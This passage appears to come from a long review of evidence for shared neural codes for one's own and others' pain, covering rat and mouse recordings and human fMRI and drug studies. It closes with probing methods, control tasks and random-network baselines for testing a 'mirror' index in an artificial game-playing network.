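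Cells in the anterior cingulate cortex respond to more than pain. In *Visual and noxious electrical stimulus-evoked membrane-potential responses in anterior cingulate cortical neurons*, Ma, Ning and colleagues (2016) studied how these cells respond to visual and painful electrical stimuli in anaesthetised rats.

In the channels, responses to the other rat's shocks and to the tone were weaker in the last five trials than in the first five, but responses to the laser did not weaken. Novelty may therefore explain some of the response to another's pain, but it does not explain the response to the rat's own pain well.

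The cells might have responded to the rats' own movement rather than to pain. Freezing is easy to rule out, because during the recordings the tone produced plenty of freezing but little cingulate activity, whereas watching shocks produced unusually little freezing and a lot of activity. Turning is harder to rule out, because observers turned and walked towards the demonstrator after a shock, turned around quickly when the laser burned them, and had some of the electrodes in a neighbouring motor area. The painless laser trials also made the rats orient, probably because they heard the button click, but the cells responded only briefly. This is evidence against turning as the explanation, although the cells could still have been responding to vigorous turning and not to glances.

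The tone had negative valence, so a cell that responds equally to anything bad should have responded to it. Most of the cells that responded to both rats' pain did not. However, the tone was the only bad event besides the laser, and it evoked weaker activity. A wider range of bad events, such as a bitter taste or the loss of an expected reward, would be a stronger test.

A single arousal signal can't explain all the cells, for the reason given above, but it could explain many of the 25 that responded only to pain, as Carrillo and colleagues acknowledge. In their muscimol experiment, the rats given salt water froze about equally when watching shocks and when hearing the tone, which suggests both were similarly frightening. But freezing is a crude measure of arousal, and the experiment included no exciting but pleasant event. The researchers recommend adding equally salient events that don't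 hurt, and measuring heart rate and pupil size.

The laser hurts now, while the tone warns of a shock to come, so a cell that signals immediate danger would respond to both rats' pain and not to the tone. Such a signal would be useful even to a rat that cares only about itself. Keysers and Gazzola argue that emotional contagion may have evolved mainly to help animals detect threats early, by using others as sentinels.

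Carrillo and colleagues suggest varying how much reason the observer has to feel safe, to separate its response to the other rat's distress from its response to its own risk. A response that shrinks as the setting becomes safer probably reflects personal danger, while one that stays the same probably reflects the other's distress. The cells responded strongly in a setting where the rats froze little, which hints that they were responding to the other's distress, but the team did not vary safety systematically.

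During training before the experiment, the observers received shocks and heard themselves squeak and jump. Carrillo and colleagues propose that this linked the sounds to the cells for the rat's own pain, so that another rat's squeaks could later activate the same cells. On this account, the squeak works somewhat like the tone, since both are sounds that once came with a shock, although the squeak activates mostly pain cells and the tone mostly others. The team predicts that experience of the laser, which causes no such squeaks, would prepare a rat less well to react to another's shock.

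An animal can have such a link without knowing whose pain it is. For example, a rat could become distressed on hearing squeaks without knowing who made them. Keysers and Gazzola therefore distinguish contagion from empathy, which also requires knowing that one feels the emotion on another's behalf. Rats and mice have some of the information this requires, since they tend to approach whichever of two animals is distressed, but this doesn't show that the cingulate cells carry it.

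### Cells that move in opposite directions

To help another, an animal must distinguish its own trouble from the other's, so cells that respond differently to the two may be as useful as cells that respond the same way to both. Wu and colleagues (2022) studied both types in rats. Mirror cells change their firing in the same direction for the rat's own pain and another's, while anti-mirror cells change it in opposite directions.

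*Research progress on the mechanisms of pain empathy*, a review by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), reports that the study found a higher proportion of mirror cells in the cingulate and a balance of the two types in the insula, another region involved in pain. Activity in both types peaked before the rat approached the other rat, touched noses with it or helped it.

The anti-mirror cells, which the CMNI would count against a network, seem as closely tied to helping as the mirror cells are. But activity that peaks just before a rat helps could equally represent the other animal's distress or preparation for the movement.

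A cell that tracked only the helper's arousal could predict helping fairly well, because arousal would also rise before helping. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (2016) describes experiments in which rats could free a trapped cagemate, and concludes that arousal plays a fundamental role in motivating them to do so. Moderate arousal predicted helping best.

Helping can also have different motives. *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior* (2026) distinguishes relief from the helper's own tension, the reward of contact with the helped animal, and the "warm glow" of helping itself. Interpreting a cell's activity before a rescue would require knowing which of these motivated the rat. One useful comparison would be the cell's activity when the rat opens the same door to reach a comfortable companion.

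### Fighting and watching a fight

Taehong Yang and colleagues (2023) found a similar double response for aggression in a part of the mouse hypothalamus that drives attacks. According to Stanford Medicine's *Mirroring aggression*, a nearly identical set of neurons fired in two male mice as they fought and in another that watched through a transparent divider. Bai, in *Scientists Discover Mirror Neurons in Mice and Find They’re Tuned to Aggression*, reports the paper's more specific claim that individual cells were active both when a mouse fought and when it witnessed a fight.

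Fights arouse spectators as well as fighters, so arousal is an obvious alternative explanation here too. The senior author, Nirao Shah, told Stanford Medicine (2023) that the cells are assessing "What kind of aggressive situation am I in?" That describes a signal about the surroundings, which could be the same in every mouse near a fight and wouldn't require the observer to represent another mouse's aggression.

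A researcher interviewed by Careaga in *Mouse Brain Cells Activate When They Witness a Fight* had a different reservation. She regards mirror neurons as a cognitive ability, whereas most evidence links this part of the hypothalamus to producing behaviour. The dispute is partly about what counts as a mirror neuron. If the cells prepare a mouse to fight whenever there is a fight nearby, they meet the simple definition, but they may represent only the observer's own readiness to attack.

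The study adds evidence that cells of this kind control behaviour. Medical Xpress (2023) calls it the first evidence that mirror neurons control the behaviour they respond to. Yang's team tested what the cells do when a mouse itself fights, but not how watching a fight affects an observer. Carrillo's team silenced the cingulate in rats that were observing others, but didn't test the rats' own pain. Showing that the brain uses a shared code for self and other would take both tests on the same cells.

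## Brain imaging of one's own and others' pain

Recording from a single human brain cell requires surgery, so most evidence about how people respond to another person's pain comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner detects changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nearby neurons. At each time point, it produces one number for each voxel, usually a cube of brain two or three millimetres wide.

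### Overlap between one's own pain and a partner's

In 2004, Tania Singer and colleagues scanned women while painfully stimulating either them or their romantic partners. Each woman learned from a symbol on a screen when her partner was in pain. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* describes how this knowledge activated the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which her own pain also activated. According to *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations*, the brainstem and cerebellum also responded in both conditions, but the somatosensory cortex, which registers touch and its location on the body, responded only to her own pain. Singer and colleagues concluded that we share the unpleasantness of another's pain but not the sensation.

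Later studies have repeatedly found activity in the same regions. *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing*, a meta-analysis, combined data from 1,112 people who observed others in pain. It found consistent activity in the anterior insula on both sides of the brain and in the middle part of the cingulate. Researchers disagree about what the overlap means.

Each voxel pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so separate cells for one's own pain and for another's could produce the overlap. In rat recordings by Carrillo and colleagues, just over half of the cingulate cells that responded to another rat's shock did not respond to the observing rat's own pain, which suggests that this kind of mixing is realistic.

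### Taking the smaller of two effects

To claim an overlap, researchers must show that a voxel responds in both conditions. The usual method is conjunction analysis, and Thomas Nichols and colleagues explained in 2005 how to do it validly. The first step is to compute a z-score for each condition, which is the size of the response divided by its uncertainty. The second is to take the smaller one:

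conjunction score = min(z for own pain, z for another's pain)

A voxel passes the conjunction test if its conjunction score, the smaller of its z-scores for own pain and another's pain, exceeds the threshold for a single test. That threshold is 1.64 at the 5% level when testing only for increases. A voxel with a z-score of 6.0 for own pain and 0.9 for another's pain has a conjunction score of 0.9, so it fails.

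Some earlier studies used a more lenient threshold, based on how large the smaller score would be if the voxel responded to neither condition. Two independent z-scores both exceed 0.76 only 5% of the time, because each does so about 22% of the time and 0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05. With a threshold of 0.76, the voxel in the example passes, although noise alone produces a z-score of 0.9 or more about 18% of the time. Passing this test shows only that the voxel responds to at least one kind of pain. (Real studies use stricter thresholds because they test tens of thousands of voxels, but the same problem arises.)

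The mirror score in the Frog and Toad network is also the smaller of two increases. Conjunction analysis divides each increase by its uncertainty, which avoids the mirror score's scale problem, and adds a threshold that noise rarely exceeds.

Even a valid conjunction shows only that the signal rises in both conditions relative to the researchers' chosen baselines. If the baseline for one's own pain is gentle warmth and the baseline for another's is a photograph of an uninjured hand, both comparisons also involve a change in unpleasantness, arousal and attention, so a voxel that tracks any of these will pass the conjunction test.

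### Pain or salience

Researchers often refer to the regions that respond to painful stimuli as the pain matrix. These include the thalamus, the somatosensory cortex, the insula and part of the cingulate. If the matrix responded only to pain, its activity in an observer would be good evidence that the observer shares the other person's pain.

Giandomenico Iannetti and André Mouraux argued in a 2010 review that the pain matrix is not specific to pain. The following year, Mouraux and colleagues gave people painful stimuli, touches, sounds and flashes of light in a single experiment. Most of the matrix responded to all four, and the response was stronger for stimuli participants found more salient.

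*The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* (Riečanský and Lamm, 2019) describes further evidence from people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare genetic condition. Tim Salomons and colleagues reported in 2016 that these people show normal activity in the pain matrix when they receive stimuli that would hurt anyone else. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues had earlier found that people with the condition also have largely normal brain responses to other people's pain, which can't have come from reliving their own pain because they had never felt any.

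Other findings suggest that activity in the pain matrix is not simply a measure of pain. Cascella, Siano and colleagues (2026) note in *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks* that this activity does not always rise with the intensity of pain people report, and that it is sensitive to novelty, expectation and attention.

But this critique also relies on overlap. A voxel that responds to both a burn and a loud noise may contain separate cells for each, just as a voxel that responds to both one's own pain and another's may. The evidence shows that activity in these regions is not enough to infer pain, but it doesn't rule out cells there that are specific to pain. In recordings made during surgery, Hutchison and colleagues found cells in the human cingulate that responded selectively to painful stimuli.

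Lamm, Nusbaum and colleagues (2007), in *What Are You Feeling?*, tried to separate the sight of an injury from the pain it causes. They showed people photographs of needles entering hands, either to give a painful injection of anaesthetic or to take a tissue sample from a hand that was already numb. The 17 participants in the analysis rated the numbed patients' pain near zero, but much of the pain matrix still responded. In the six regions examined most closely, the overall response was similar for numbed and normal hands.

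This suggests that much of the response doesn't depend on whether the other person is in pain. However, the researchers had told participants that the numbed patients would still find the procedure unpleasant, and participants rated it as clearly unpleasant. The response could therefore reflect shared discomfort, or equally alarm at the sight of a needle. The right anterior insula did show some sensitivity to pain itself, responding less to numbed hands than to normal ones when participants were judging how much the needle hurt.

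### Patterns across voxels

If the cells for one's own pain and for another's are separate, they are probably not mixed in the same proportions everywhere. One voxel might have slightly more of the first kind and its neighbour slightly more of the second. Multivariate pattern analysis uses these differences. Like the decoder in the rat experiment, it computes a weighted sum, but of voxel activity. Researchers choose the weights so that this sum, called the pattern response, predicts a measure such as how much pain a person reports. They can then apply the same weights to scans of the person watching someone else in pain.

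Pattern analysis is more informative than overlap, but it doesn't identify individual cells. If two separate populations of neurons were mixed in the same proportions in every voxel, a pattern that detects activity in one would also detect activity in the other.

#### Separate patterns

*Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) provides the strongest evidence for separate patterns. In the main experiment, the researchers scanned 28 people while heating their forearms and feet to 46, 47 or 48 °C. In another session, the same people looked at photographs of injured hands and feet and imagined the injuries happening to themselves. Average pain ratings were similar in both sessions.

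The usual overlap analysis again picked out the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate. Krishnan and colleagues then tested a pattern developed in earlier research to measure a person's own pain. They compared each participant's high-pain and low-pain scans to see which produced the larger pattern response. When the pain was the participant's own, the high-pain scan did so in all 28 people, but for the photographs it did so in only 32% of them, where chance would be 50%.

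They also trained a new pattern on the photographs and tested it only on people left out of the training. It was right for every participant on the photographs and for 64% on the participants' own pain, which is not significantly above chance. The pattern for one's own pain drew mainly on the insula, cingulate and somatosensory cortex, while the pattern for others' pain drew on regions that also help people think about what others believe and want.

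As Krishnan and colleagues argue, these results are evidence that the patterns don't simply track arousal. Both kinds of pain are arousing, so a pattern that tracked only arousal should have responded to both.

The evidence that nothing is shared is weaker. With 28 people, a result of 64% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 46% to 79%, so the pattern for others' pain may work moderately well on one's own pain. The pattern for one's own pain is less likely to work on others' pain, because the range for the 32% result is about 18% to 51%.

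Krishnan and colleagues also trained separate patterns within the regions of overlap, and these did not transfer either. But the local patterns for others' pain detected even others' pain poorly, with accuracies of 71% in the insula and 57% in the cingulate. Patterns that perform poorly on the task they were trained for are unlikely to work on another, whether or not the two kinds of pain share a code.

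#### Patterns shared with disgust and unfairness

In Krishnan's main experiment, participants felt their own pain from heat on the skin but saw others' pain in photographs, so some of the difference between the patterns may come from the senses involved. Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Tusche and colleagues (2016) matched the two conditions more closely in *Cross-modal representations of first-hand and vicarious pain, disgust and fairness*. They scanned 19 women as each received painful electric shocks or disgusting tastes, adjusted to be equally unpleasant, and as she saw a companion receive the same. The women also played a game in which strangers offered them or the companion fair or unfair shares of some money.

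The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish each unpleasant event from a neutral version, and measured their success with d′, which is zero at chance. In the left anterior insula and the middle cingulate, a classifier trained on a woman's own pain could also detect her companion's pain (d′ of at least 0.21) and disgust (d′ of at least 0.30). Classifiers in these regions also transferred between pain and unfair offers. A code for unpleasantness, rather than one specific to pain, would produce this transfer to disgust and unfairness.

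In the right anterior insula, by contrast, classifiers could detect pain, disgust and unfairness separately, but with one exception they did not transfer between different events or between self and other. Activity patterns in this region therefore seem to differ according to what is happening and to whom.

These effects are small. A d′ of 0.30 means that a classifier favouring neither answer is correct about 56% of the time. The experiment included no exciting, pleasant event, so Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that the shared patterns might reflect arousal or salience instead of unpleasantness.

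#### Partly shared patterns

*Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2020) used a much larger sample of 238 people. Participants saw photographs of limbs being injured and of faces in pain, along with harmless versions of each. A pattern trained on the limb photographs picked out injured limbs 96% of the time and faces in pain 69% of the time. A pattern trained on the face photographs picked out faces in pain 88% of the time and injured limbs 78% of the time. The two kinds of photograph therefore seem to evoke partly similar responses.

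Zhou and colleagues then trained a general pattern on both kinds of photograph and applied it to scans of other people receiving painful heat. It distinguished high from low heat with 94% accuracy, but distinguished disturbing photographs that did not show pain from neutral ones with only 59% accuracy. A pattern trained on the disturbing photographs did not predict heat pain. These results are the best evidence so far of a shared response that is more specific than general negative feeling.

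The experiment is less conclusive about arousal. Painful heat is both more intense and more painful than milder heat, and the experiment included no equally intense sensation that didn't hurt. It also tested transfer in only one direction, from others' pain to one's own, but a code that serves both should also transfer the other way.

The table compares the main results. The accuracies come from different comparisons, so they are not on exactly the same scale.

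| Study | Pattern trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan and colleagues | Own pain | Own pain, high or low | 100% |
| | Own pain | Others' pain, high or low | 32% |
| | Others' pain | Others' pain, high or low | 100% |
| | Others' pain | Own pain, high or low | 64% |
| Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Own pain | Companion's pain or neutral | d′ of at least 0.21 |
| | Own pain | Companion's disgust or neutral | d′ of at least 0.30 |
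| Zhou and colleagues | Others' pain | Others' pain or harmless | 91% |
| | Others' pain | Own pain, high or low | 94% |
| | Others' pain | Disturbing or neutral photographs | 59% |

Krishnan's and Zhou's teams, which both included Tor Wager, each produced a pattern that detects others' pain very well, but the weights of the two patterns are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the instructions may be responsible, since Krishnan's participants had to rate their responses while Zhou's only looked. Krishnan's participants were also imagining the injuries happening to themselves. Because at least two very different sets of weights can detect others' pain, a pattern's success at detecting it does not show that the pattern is the brain's own code for it.

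### Reducing one's own pain

Overlap and patterns in brain activity are both correlational evidence. Markus Rütgen, Claus Lamm and their colleagues in Vienna tried a causal test. If we use the same process for our own pain and for another person's, reducing our own pain should also reduce our response to theirs.

Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, gave people an inert pill and led them to believe it was a strong painkiller. Participants then received shocks or saw symbols that meant another person was receiving one. They reported less pain from their own shocks than people who took no pill did. They also rated the other person's pain lower, found it less unpleasant to witness, and showed weaker responses to it in the left anterior insula and middle cingulate. Naltrexone, which blocks the body's natural opioids, removed the placebo's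 effects on both kinds of pain.

These results show that some process affects responses to both one's own and others' pain, but it might be a general one. For example, a person who believes in the pill may simply feel calmer. In 2021, Rütgen and colleagues tested this with unpleasant touch. The placebo made the touch less unpleasant too, both when participants felt it and when they witnessed it, which suggests that part of the effect is general. But naltrexone reversed only the effects on pain, so the team concluded that another part is specific to pain.

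#### Why the task matters

In the Vienna experiments, participants learned from a cue that another person was receiving a shock, but didn't see an injury. Other experiments use photographs of injured body parts, which draw attention to where the injury is and activate the somatosensory cortex more strongly. A placebo might therefore affect different regions in the two tasks.

In *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020) used a fake magnetic device as a placebo and scanned 24 people chosen because they had responded to it. Participants viewed photographs of needles in hands and feet. The device reduced activity in the posterior insula, a more sensory region than the ones affected in Vienna, but only for photographs of pain. Before showing the photographs, however, the researchers told participants that the device would also relieve the feelings caused by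 seeing others in pain. The effect might therefore come directly from that suggestion, without any transfer from the participants' own pain.

Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, ran a more specific test. They put a placebo gel on each participant's right hand and a control gel on the left. To make the placebo convincing, they secretly weakened the shocks to the right hand. They then showed photographs of accidents to right and left hands to 45 people for whom the placebo had worked. If we use the sensory code for our own right hand to understand an injury to someone else's, the placebo should have reduced the response to injured right hands in particular.

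Neither the ratings nor the brain activity showed the effect that a shared code would predict. The anterior insula responded more strongly to injured right hands than to injured left ones, which is the opposite of the prediction. An earlier test of the same people, which used cues, also found no effect specific to one hand.

This is compatible with the 2015 results. The earlier experiment compared people with and without a placebo, so it could detect a general reduction in response to others' pain. Hartmann and colleagues compared two hands of the same person, so a reduction that affected both hands equally would cancel out. Their result counts against sharing the sensation in a particular body part, but the unpleasantness could still be shared.

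#### A drug without the belief

A placebo works through belief, so participants might also rate another person's pain lower because they expect everything to hurt less. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, tried to avoid this by giving 35 people naltrexone without a placebo painkiller. Each participant took naltrexone in one session and an inert pill in another, and was told both times that the pill would improve the brain scans.

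Naltrexone blocks the body's own pain relief, so Braunstein and colleagues expected it to increase both kinds of pain. Instead, participants rated their own shocks as less painful and found it less unpleasant to see another person receive one. Their ratings of how much the other person was suffering did not change significantly. A technical fault made the brain scans unusable.

Braunstein and colleagues interpret the matching decreases as support for a shared mechanism. They argue that a general dulling of experience would also have lowered the ratings of the other person's suffering. But those ratings are judgements about someone else, whereas the two that fell describe the participant's own feelings, so a drug that dulled all feelings could lower those two without changing the judgements. Asking participants to rate something pleasant, or unpleasant but painless, would have helped to test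 whether the drug had this general effect.

Other drug research also suggests a broad effect. Hartmann and colleagues cite experiments by another laboratory in which a real painkiller reduced empathy for pain. They also cite later work that found a similar effect on empathy for positive feelings, which a process specific to pain would not explain.

The effects of placebos on empathy are not yet well established either. *ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia* reports that a placebo reduced people's own pain but not their ratings of another person's pain, though it made the other's pain slightly less unpleasant to witness. Braunstein and colleagues acknowledge that the placebo studies they rely on all come from their own laboratory and that no other laboratory has replicated them yet.

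### Where the dispute stands in 2026

The results may conflict partly because people differ in how they respond to others' pain. As many as a quarter of people say they feel pain themselves when they see someone else hurt. Li, Racey and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, recruited 40 such people and 25 who reported no such feelings. The participants received shocks and saw cues that the experimenter was being shocked. Classifiers were less accurate at distinguishing participants' own shocks from the experimenter's in the people who felt others' pain, which suggests that these people responded more similarly to both.

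Across all participants, a classifier trained on own pain could detect others' pain in the right insula and in the cingulate on both sides. Classifiers trained on others' pain could detect own pain in every region tested, which is surprising because they could not detect others' pain itself above chance. The signal for others' pain may have been too weak to detect reliably, and the signal for own pain strong enough for even a poor classifier to pick up. But the same lightning symbols showed the shock's strength in both conditions, with one symbol for no pain and two or three for pain. Some of the transfer might therefore reflect a response to the symbols, or to the warning they gave.

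Researchers who favour shared representations no longer treat overlapping activity as sufficient evidence for them. Braunstein and colleagues describe sharing at several levels, from general arousal, through how good or bad a state is, to features specific to pain. Zaki and colleagues take a similar view, that we should ask which components two experiences have in common. The Vienna group also found little evidence that we share another person's bodily sensation in a particular place.

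However, Krishnan and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that local patterns might carry weak information shared between one's own and others' pain, and that their method was not the most sensitive way to detect it. Wager has since co-authored the study by Zhou and colleagues, which reports that a pattern for others' pain also predicts one's own.

Researchers still dispute how much of the shared response is specific to pain. The results of Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues favour a general response to unpleasant events, while those of Zhou and colleagues favour a more pain-specific response, particularly in the middle part of the insula. None of these pattern studies included an intense but pleasant event for both self and other, so arousal could explain at least part of their findings.

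## Probes, transfer tests and untrained networks

The pattern studies of pain tested whether a classifier trained on a person's own pain could detect someone else's. Researchers can run the same test on an artificial network, where they can read every activation exactly and compare the network with untrained copies.

### Training a probe

To train a distress probe for the Frog and Toad network, a researcher would label a large set of game states "distress" or "calm", run the network on each one and record the activations in one layer. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products, and classifies the state as "distress" if the total exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold to keep mistakes low, and the researcher then measures accuracy on states that weren't used in training.

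Even perfect probe accuracy wouldn't show that the network uses the information. If we set all of L1N7's outgoing weights to zero, its activations would stay the same, so a probe could read them as well as before, but L1N7 could no longer affect any move.

### Training on self and testing on other

If the training states include both Frog's distress and Toad's, a probe can succeed by combining units that respond only to Frog with units that respond only to Toad, so its accuracy is not evidence of shared coding. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used a form of cross-condition transfer, which is a stricter test.

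Monkeys saw one of four images at a time. They had to release a button for two of the images and keep holding it for the other two. Correct responses to two of the images earned a drink. Each of two contexts had its own rules for all four images, and the context switched without warning after 50 to 70 trials. Once the monkeys had seen one image under the new rules, they did better than chance on images they hadn't yet seen in that context, so they had apparently worked out that the context had changed.

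Bernardi and colleagues wanted to know whether cells in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex represented the context in a general form. Their test has five steps:

1. Record the firing rates of many cells in each kind of trial.
2. Train a decoder to tell the two contexts apart, using only rewarded trials.
3. Apply the same decoder, unchanged, to unrewarded trials.
4. Repeat this with other choices of training and test trials, and average the accuracy.
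5. Compare the average with the accuracy expected if each kind of trial had a random firing pattern of its own.

The last step is needed because random patterns can pass an ordinary decoding test. Four images in two contexts make eight kinds of trial, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. With enough cells and little noise, a decoder can learn any of these splits even from random patterns, but in that case what it learns from rewarded trials won't help with unrewarded ones. In the monkeys, the decoders transferred in the hippocampus and in both prefrontal areas recorded.

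The average activations for self calm, self distressed, other calm and other distressed are four points in activation space. If they form a rectangle, with distress along one side and identity along the adjacent side, a distress probe trained on self cases will also work on other cases. A second probe can still identify who is in distress, so distress coding can be shared while self and other remain distinguishable.

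Wyrick's published averages allow a rough version of this test on the first layer of the detailed Frog and Toad network. A very simple probe gives each unit a weight equal to its Frog increase, so L1N7 gets 0.05162 and L1N9 gets −0.00752. It puts the threshold halfway between the average totals for calm and for Frog's distress. The average total rises by 0.00841 when Frog is in distress and by 0.00463 when Toad is. That is 55% as much, only just past the threshold, so the probe would probably miss many of Toad's distress states. A probe built from the Toad increases does worse, rising only 43% as much for Frog's distress as for Toad's. (With the lower Frog averages from Wyrick's second table, the figures are 62% and 36%.)

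The 17 Frog increases and the 17 Toad increases form two patterns at an angle of about 61°, where 0° would mean the same pattern and 90° would mean unrelated ones. The network's responses to the two players' distress therefore overlap only partly.

### Why arousal transfers too

Suppose a layer encodes only arousal, with a value of 0 for anyone who is calm and 1 for anyone in distress. A probe trained to separate calm from distress in the self would set its threshold at 0.5 and would classify the other's states perfectly. The probe's transfer from self to other therefore can't distinguish a shared code for distress from a shared code for arousal.

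The remedy is to add a third class of event that is as arousing as distress, such as a big win. The researcher trains the probe to tell the self's distress from the self's wins, then tests it on the other's distress and wins. The table shows how accurate each probe would be on the other's states if there were no noise and both classes were equally common.

| What the layer carries | Distress or calm | Distress or equally arousing win |
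|---|---|---|
| Arousal only | 100% | 50% |
| Distress, with separate codes for self and other | 50% | 50% |
| Distress, with one code for both | 100% | 100% |

The arousal levels must match closely. If distress has an arousal value of 1 and a win has 0.8, a probe with a threshold of 0.9 can again score 100% from arousal alone. A safer design varies the intensity of both, from a lost coin to a broken leg and from a small prize to a large one, so that arousal no longer indicates the kind of event. A code for negative valence would also score 100% in both columns, so ruling that out requires another class, an equally intense misfortune of a different kind.

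### Control tasks

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn almost any set of labels, so its success may reflect the probe's own abilities. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied probes that label words in a sentence as nouns, verbs and so on. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which applies the method, describes how to build a control task in two steps. First give each word in the vocabulary a random label, and then relabel all the sentences accordingly. If "walk" happens to get the label "adjective", it is an adjective everywhere. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the new labels and calculates

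selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the arbitrary labels.

If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the arbitrary ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and it may have mostly memorised which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on parts of speech, which is a good reason to prefer them.

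Other researchers have criticised the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best way to do the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label, so it is a poor match for the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case in which selectivity was misleading. A new kind of probe scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on arbitrary labels, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests had shown the opposite. Activations that identify a word help a probe predict its arbitrary label, because the label depends only on the word, yet the method assumes that activations can't help with such labels.

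A control task also won't reveal that a probe detects only arousal. Such a probe has high selectivity because it does well on real distress labels and badly on arbitrary ones. A more specific control is to shuffle the labels only among events of similar arousal. Suppose that 80 of 100 intense events and 20 of 100 mild events involve distress. A probe that detects only arousal is right 80% of the time. Shuffling within each group keeps these counts the same, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can also reach 80%, and the gap between the two is zero. If a probe trained on the real labels scores 95%, the extra 15 points must come from something other than arousal.

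*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind for probes that predict whether copying a language model's internal state from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising early states. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled-label controls. On average, their chance of ranking a random success above a random failure was higher by 0.284 in one language model and 0.263 in another.

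### What untrained networks can already do

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing thousands of voxels, some of which will seem to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main patterns of variation in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5% significance level without correction for multiple comparisons. A simple probe also predicted whether a review was positive better than chance, even though randomizing the weights had removed everything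 BERT learned in training.

Correcting for multiple tests removes the weak correlations, but the probe succeeds because a random network scrambles its input without destroying the information in it. "Awful" and "superb" still produce different activations, and the probe can learn that difference from labelled reviews. Comparing the probe's accuracy with guessing therefore credits the network with information that was already in the words.

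The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many random copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, it is about 0.0099, and the result is significant at the 5% level if at most four of them match the trained network.

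The researchers tried this with 100 random networks on three tasks. For positive and negative film reviews, now with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better than those on random networks. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia language model. The researchers kept its trained embeddings (the numbers that represent each word at the input) and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38. The final trained layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, so the model had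 learned something about geography beyond what its embeddings contained.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. Researchers often have a language model describe each feature from the text that activates it, then test how well the description identifies other text that activates the feature. Heap and colleagues applied this method to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when they gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred.

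The features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular words, while those from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that the usual scores are not enough to show that sparse autoencoders find something in trained networks, not that they find nothing. They also cite work on chess, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. How much a random network can do depends on the input, so the baseline has to be measured for each task.

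Untrained vision networks can contain units that look specialised. In 2021, Gwangsu Kim, Se-Bum Paik and colleagues showed pictures of dots to an image-recognition network with random weights and found units that responded most to a particular number of dots. The same year, Seungdae Baek, Paik and colleagues found units in an untrained network that responded more to faces than to other objects.

### A null distribution for the CMNI

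An untrained Frog and Toad network probably contains "mirror neurons" too. Frog's distress changes a first-layer unit's sum by five times the unit's weight on Frog's square, and Toad's distress changes it by four times the weight on Toad's square. The players have the same abilities and move at random, so over many states they should visit much the same squares. A unit's average response to either player's distress therefore depends mainly on its average weight over those squares. With random weights, that average is positive for about half the units, and those units will tend to respond to both players' distress.

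On this reasoning, we would expect a random layer of 17 units to have eight or nine such units, twice as many as if the two responses were independent. The trained layer has five. The angle between the Frog and Toad patterns should also be close to 0° in a random network, compared with 61° in the trained one. If these predictions are right, training made the network's responses to the two players' distress less alike, and the remaining overlap could be left over from a number code that uses 9 for both. Running a few random networks would test these predictions.

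A proper test of the index could work like this:

1. Build 1,000 networks with the same layers as the trained one and random weights.
2. Run the same game states through all of them, and record the hidden units but not the four outputs.
3. Divide each unit's mirror score by the standard deviation of its activation, and give a score of zero to units that are never active.
4. Average the scores in each network, and use the formula above to compare the trained network with the random ones.

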